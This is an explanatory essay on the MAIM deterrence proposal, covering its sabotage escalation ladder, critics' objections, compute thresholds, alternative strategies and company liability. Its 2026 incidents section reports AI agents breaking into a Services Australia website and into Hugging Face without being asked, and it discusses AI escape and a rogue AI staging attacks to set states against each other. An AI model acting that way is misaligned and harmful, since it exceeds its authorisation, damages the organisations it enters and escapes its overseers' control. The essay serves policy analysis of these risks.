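MAIM, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, is based on rival governments' fear of a country that builds a superintelligence. That country could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, or endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and a government that starts one should expect sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, even though no treaty describes it.

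The clearest trigger is what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research needed to design the next generation of AIs. They imagine an AI that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, ten years of AI development would take one year. They expect a state that ran such a process at full speed to lose control of it.

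Rivals would respond in steps, beginning with the least violent:

1. They spy on the AI company's messages, staff and buildings.
2. They sabotage the project secretly, for example by making its chips fail more often or spoiling the training so that the finished AI works badly.
3. They openly attack data centres or power stations with malicious software, or delete the project's code.
4. They attack the same sites physically, for example with missiles.
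5. They attack many data centres at once or threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary, and they want states to get better at cyberattacks to avoid needing them. But secret sabotage can fail as a deterrent because training runs often go wrong on their own. This helps to hide the saboteur, but a company that blames a software bug has received no warning and will try again.

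Several measures would make the standoff more stable. Each side should know what the other would attack and how, so that it doesn't mistake the sabotage of one data centre for the start of a war. Countries should build large data centres far from cities to limit deaths from a strike. They should also let rivals inspect them closely enough to tell a dangerous project from a service that answers customers' questions, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments.

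The most unusual condition is that countries agree not to fortify their data centres, because a government that saw a rival burying its computers would fear that the rival was preparing to build a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site takes three to five times as long to build, and that a whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Its builders would still have to worry about hackers and disloyal staff.

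### Attacking first instead of hitting back

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. But a state practising MAIM threatens to act before its rival has attacked anyone, rather than to retaliate after an attack as a nuclear power does.

This difference affects how long a government can safely wait. A nuclear power whose submarines would survive an attack can wait, but under MAIM waiting is dangerous. A rival that finishes its superintelligence may be able to block any sabotage, so the threat of sabotage stops working when it matters most. Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM therefore reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace. That peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without facing retaliation.

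Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference but don't think it is a flaw. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. On their account, MAIM doesn't require a state to survive an attack and hit back, or even to know who sabotaged whom. A company will hesitate to spend billions on a project that somebody is likely to wreck.

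The history of preventive attacks is less encouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed striking the Soviet Union before it became a nuclear power, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries built nuclear weapons. The United States did act against Iran's nuclear programme, but by spring 2026 the two countries were at war.

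Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different doubt, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or its rivals sabotage it. If the two losses are equal, the state might as well race.

The rule for when an AI should attack also applies to a government deciding whether to race. Suppose the government values winning the race at 1 and holding back at 0.3. If being sabotaged is also worth 0.3 to it, any chance of winning makes racing worthwhile. If being sabotaged is worth 0, it should race only if its chance of winning is above 30%.

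Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that sabotage would leave a state worse off than restraint. Under MAIM, rivals aim their threats at the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so a state that avoids these could keep the rest of its AI industry. A state that races would have to pay for extra protection, might lose ordinary data centres too, and would confirm its rivals' suspicions. This largely answers the objection, provided that rivals leave ordinary AI alone. If they tried to stop all advanced AI, a state would have much less to gain from restraint.

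### Red lines and hidden projects

Several critics argue that MAIM can't work because nobody has said exactly what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a clear enough red line, and that deterrence doesn't need an exact one. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has tested that threat by bringing down the US power grid. Courts also enforce laws with vague words such as "reasonable".

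A threat can be vague and still work. But the automation of research is harder to notice than a blackout, because it is gradual and happens inside a company. Suppose AIs do 20% of a company's research one year, 60% the next and 95% the year after. No single day marks the start of the recursion. The company could truthfully say that people still check the results, and its rivals would have to decide whether those checks were meaningful.

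Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. If so, no single moment will justify starting a war. But there may also be no moment when one country suddenly gains control over the rest, so MAIM would be both less practical and less necessary. If progress is sudden, MAIM would have a clearer trigger but less time to work. David Abecassis, another critic, suggests that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that if it turned out to be faster, inspections could support earlier red lines.

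Rivals would also have to find the project. Suppose that 2% of a country's large AI projects are dangerous, and that spies flag 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 27% of the flagged projects would be dangerous, so nearly three in four strikes on flagged projects would hit a harmless one. If inspections cut the share of harmless projects flagged to 0.5%, about 79% of the flagged projects would be dangerous.

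Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and that security at most AI companies is lax. So a rival would plausibly learn of a large project. It is less clear whether spies could judge how close the project was to success, which they would need to know before recommending an attack. Inspections would help, but a government planning to cheat would be the least likely to allow them.

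### Hundreds of targets

Mazarr's most practical objection is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A threat to attack those sites is hard to believe because carrying it out could start the kind of war it was supposed to prevent.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years, because that supply depends on a few fragile links. To stop one project, a rival would need to disable only that project's sites, perhaps with software.

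This answers the objection if the project can't easily move. Suppose a country has 300 AI data centres with 10,000 chips each, and a dangerous project is using ten of the centres. Disabling those ten would stop the work temporarily, but the government could take over ten more. Even if the rival destroyed 270 of the 300, the country would still have 300,000 chips. Whether that is enough for a superintelligence depends on how much computing power it needs.

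A strike on a data centre achieves much more before a model's training ends than a week afterwards. A finished model may fit on a single disk, so destroying the data centre doesn't destroy the model if its owners have kept a copy somewhere else. They would still need many chips to run it on a large scale.

### Whether data centres are the right target

Hendrycks and colleagues call computing power a core determinant of what AI can do. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects, so they are easier to count, track and destroy than ideas.

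Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer arithmetic operations, so a threshold based on the number of operations may once have covered all the most capable models but later miss new ones that are just as capable. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

Progress in algorithms is compatible with the correlation that Hendrycks and colleagues cite. Among cars built in the same year, those with bigger engines tend to go faster, but a small modern engine can outperform a large old one. Computing power may likewise explain most of the difference between models of similar age, while algorithms explain why a new model can match an old one with much less hardware.

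A rival that watched only the largest AI sites could miss a training run of 10^26 operations. A company could finish one in 100 days with about 29,000 chips, if each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can manage during training. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would need around 40 megawatts, whereas developers are designing the largest sites to use a gigawatt or more. If better algorithms then cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, the company could train an equally capable model in the same time with about 3,200 chips two years later.

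However, companies also need computing power for the many experiments they run before the final training run. In Hendrycks and colleagues' example of an intelligence recursion, 10,000 AI copies, each working at 100 times human speed, would do the work of a million researchers. If each researcher's worth of work takes 10^14 operations per second, as Karnofsky assumed for one AI copy, they would need about 250,000 of the same chips, before counting any experiments. That is more than eight times as many as for the training run, and much harder to hide.

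Data centres therefore remain a sensible target for stopping a very large automated research effort, but not for preventing anyone from training a highly capable model, and they may become a worse target for that purpose as algorithms improve. A state could try to sabotage the algorithms instead. It could delete the code, but there are probably backups, and researchers would still know how the algorithms work. Removing that knowledge would mean threatening or killing scientists.

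Hendrycks and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They suggested that AI inspectors could help in "the far future", when AI development might need less computing power or be less concentrated. If algorithms keep improving quickly, governments may need these inspectors much sooner.

### Whether sabotage would stay limited

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government would study the other's AI projects almost paranoidly and might attack because of a misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence is dangerous with or without MAIM. They argue that a frightened government might attack even without MAIM, and that an agreed set of escalating responses would at least give it other steps to try before launching missiles.

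They also reject Rehman and colleagues' description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive". They see the country seeking total dominance as the aggressor, and sabotage of its project as self-defence.

Their reply shows that MAIM didn't create the danger, but not that MAIM reduces it. An agreed escalation ladder helps if both sides would otherwise have gone straight to missile strikes, but it does harm if both would otherwise have done nothing, because each now trains and equips people to attack the other. A government that has promised to respond also loses credibility if it sees a forbidden project and holds back, which might push it into an attack it doesn't want.

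The attacker also can't control how its victim interprets the sabotage. Suppose malware cuts the electricity to a data centre and also blacks out a nearby air base. The attacker may see this as the third step on the escalation ladder, while the victim thinks an invasion is about to begin.

### Three incidents from 2026

Two reports in September 2026 raised the fear that AI could start a war by accident. Both described events from earlier in the year.

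The first appeared on 18 September. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring saying a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce it (Biddle, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, The Intercept, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. They called off the operation after officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026).

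CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". Nobody has said publicly what the ship was carrying. If the sources are right, an AI made a mistake about what a state was doing, and people nearly acted on it. The incident was serious, but no AI had attacked anyone or escaped anyone's control.

The other report concerned a real attack by an AI. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke, without being asked, into a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance. It retrieved some data that wasn't public, but the government said the agent had not accessed personal information. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), an opinion article by Cory Alpert, argues that the breach raised for the first time the prospect of AI causing hostile actions without any political decision.

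No government seems to have mistaken this breach for an attack by a foreign state, because nobody in Australia noticed it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used documents released to parliament to work out who knew about it and when:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old test and training runs | 54 |
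| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a flaw | 88 |

The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

The closest thing to a mistaken accusation came from the break-in at Hugging Face in July. According to Open Forum's *Running amok*, the company first thought that an AI laboratory, presumably a Chinese one, had attacked it deliberately. In the public statement quoted by DW, Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, said only that the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. He didn't mention China.

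The ship incident shows that armed forces may act quickly on a false report, and the other two show that AI agents can attack organisations without the agents' owners knowing. The three incidents make it easier to imagine a government mistaking an AI's action for an act of state, though none is a confirmed case of this.

MAIM would make this kind of mistake more dangerous. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese AI laboratory while looking for data, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Investigators in Beijing would correctly trace the attack to American computers, and it would look like the sabotage that MAIM leads them to expect. China might retaliate before the American government knew about the break-in. A rogue AI could also stage such an attack to turn the two countries against each other.

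The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes proposals to reduce the risk, under which the two countries would limit AI in nuclear systems, require human control over major cyberattacks, and open a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. The hotline would give them the private channel that players in the Robot Insurgency exercises wanted. But a president can't explain an incident that the company responsible hasn't reported, and in the Australian case reporting took 83 days.

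### Alternatives to threatening sabotage

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A rival would then have less to gain from attacking, and Americans would have less reason to panic if the rival moved ahead. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or to slow it down.

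Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, is similar. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch those projects closely, and try not to fall far behind. Each would also hide, scatter and harden its data centres. This contradicts MAIM's advice to leave them exposed, so the two plans are hard to combine.

Hardening an AI company against rivals such as China could also help contain the company's own AI, which might escape through the same flaw in its messaging software that rival spies could use to get in. Hendrycks and colleagues also want better security, to stop terrorists from stealing models, but every improvement makes sabotage by rivals harder. A country worried about a rogue AI probably gains more from security at the company training it than from giving rivals easy access.

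AGI Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium would do little to stop anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence. They are strategies for surviving a period of rivalry, and they treat the loss of control as one danger among several. Mazarr's plan includes work on alignment and control, but a country could follow the rest of it perfectly and still build an AI it couldn't control.

Under multi-sovereign deterrence, several states would each have a powerful AI, and none would attack because the others could retaliate. This might stop one government from dominating the world, but it would also give more governments the chance to make a fatal mistake. If each of five states independently had a 5% chance of losing control of its AI, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one would. The threat of retaliation wouldn't help, because it is aimed at governments and the escaped AI would no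 longer be under a government's control.

An international halt addresses the danger more directly, since nobody can lose control of an AI that hasn't been built. Hendrycks and colleagues object to a voluntary halt because armed forces want many of the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think a treaty would be worthless without verification or the threat of force.

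Verification would start with the chips. Sellers could record who owned each one, tamper-evident cameras could show that it was still in place, and inspectors could visit. A chip's response time could also help to prove its location. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip answers a message within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of the sender. Several such measurements from different places would show roughly where the chip was, as long as nobody had extracted the secret key that identifies it.

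Inspectors are more likely to catch a long project than a short one. If they had an independent 10% chance of discovering a secret project each month, they would catch 72% of projects that took a year but only 27% of those that took three months. Better algorithms could shorten projects, and so undermine a halt as well as MAIM. They would also weaken a treaty that limited training runs to 10^26 operations. If algorithms cut the computing needed to a third each year, after three years a legal run could produce a model that would once have needed 27 times the limit. The treaty's members would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict research on algorithms too.

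| Approach | What governments do | Could it stop somebody from building the AI? | What might help if the AI escaped anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Threaten to sabotage dangerous projects | Yes, if builders believe the threat | Tools for disabling data centres |
| AGI Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium | Make their own systems hard to disrupt | Hardly | Sturdier networks and infrastructure |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence | Each keep a powerful AI and the means to retaliate | No, since several states build one | Other states' AIs, if they are loyal |
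| Verified halt | Stop, and let others check | Yes, if inspectors catch cheats in time | Records of where the chips are |

MAIM and a verified halt are more similar than they seem. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will push rivals into accepting inspections, which could then support an enforceable agreement. Supporters of a halt also need a way to respond to a country that breaks it. The two camps disagree mainly about whether governments should start with threats or with an agreement. Starting with an agreement seems safer because inspectors could correct false alarms that might otherwise lead to attacks, but it requires governments that want an agreement.

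In September 2026 neither the United States nor China seemed willing to slow AI development. *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kennedy, 2026) reported that there was no prospect of an AI truce when President Xi visited Washington, and quoted President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Beijing regarded calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Huawei's chairman wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks Americans were debating. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed halting advanced AI development in the United States, but an American halt wouldn't bind other countries.

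### What deters companies

A government can deter the companies on its own territory without threatening missile strikes. It can make them pay for the harm they cause, or require them to get a licence before they do something dangerous.

Governments began to threaten OpenAI with legal action soon after the Hugging Face break-in. In August 2026 a group of state attorneys general warned the company in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that they intended to take "decisive action" to protect their citizens. California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

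The word "foreseeable" matters because nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the attack. After the Australian breach, the company said that its models "took actions we did not intend", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). This might help OpenAI against criminal charges, which an Australian inquiry has been considering, because many crimes require intent, but it is a much weaker defence against a claim of carelessness. If California wins, other companies will have reason to expect that they must pay for what their agents do, even if nobody ordered it.

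Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose a project would earn $20 million but has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in damage. The company would pay $50 million on average, so it should make the project safer or cancel it. Now suppose a company worth $500 billion could earn $20 billion from a project with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The average harm is $100 billion, five times what the project would earn. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its own expected cost is only $5 billion, and it can still expect a profit. Liability also can't make a company pay for an AI that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

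Courts and regulators could partly correct this by punishing near misses severely. If the company in the second example expected one near miss on average, a penalty of more than $15 billion for each would make the project unprofitable. California's suit could therefore affect companies' behavior even though the Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, but only if the penalty is large compared with what they expect to earn.

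Penalties also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Australian breach by reviewing billions of past runs, and a company that expected a fine for whatever it found might review fewer. The Australian prime minister's department investigated the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that the government had not designed its procedures for incidents of this kind, and recommended that Australia consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour within a fixed time. Such a rule would work better if hiding an incident left a company far worse off than reporting it.

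A licence works earlier, because a company has to satisfy a regulator before it goes ahead, and its ability to pay doesn't matter. The United States already has something similar. In June 2026, according to DW, President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before public release, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

But a review before public release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, in which an unreleased model took part, or the break-in at the Australian website, which was carried out by an internal agent without the usual safeguards. To prevent an escape, a regulator would have to approve risky training and internal use as well. It would also have to choose carefully which models to examine, since a rule that covered only those trained with more than 10^26 operations could miss a growing number of dangerous models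 as algorithms improved.

Fear of punishment may not deter people who already accept much greater risks. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at more than 10%, but did not resign. Someone who keeps building AI despite that belief is unlikely to stop because of a lawsuit. Many people in the industry argue that if they stopped, a less careful competitor would take their place. If they believe this, a rule that also binds their competitors should influence them more than a larger fine.
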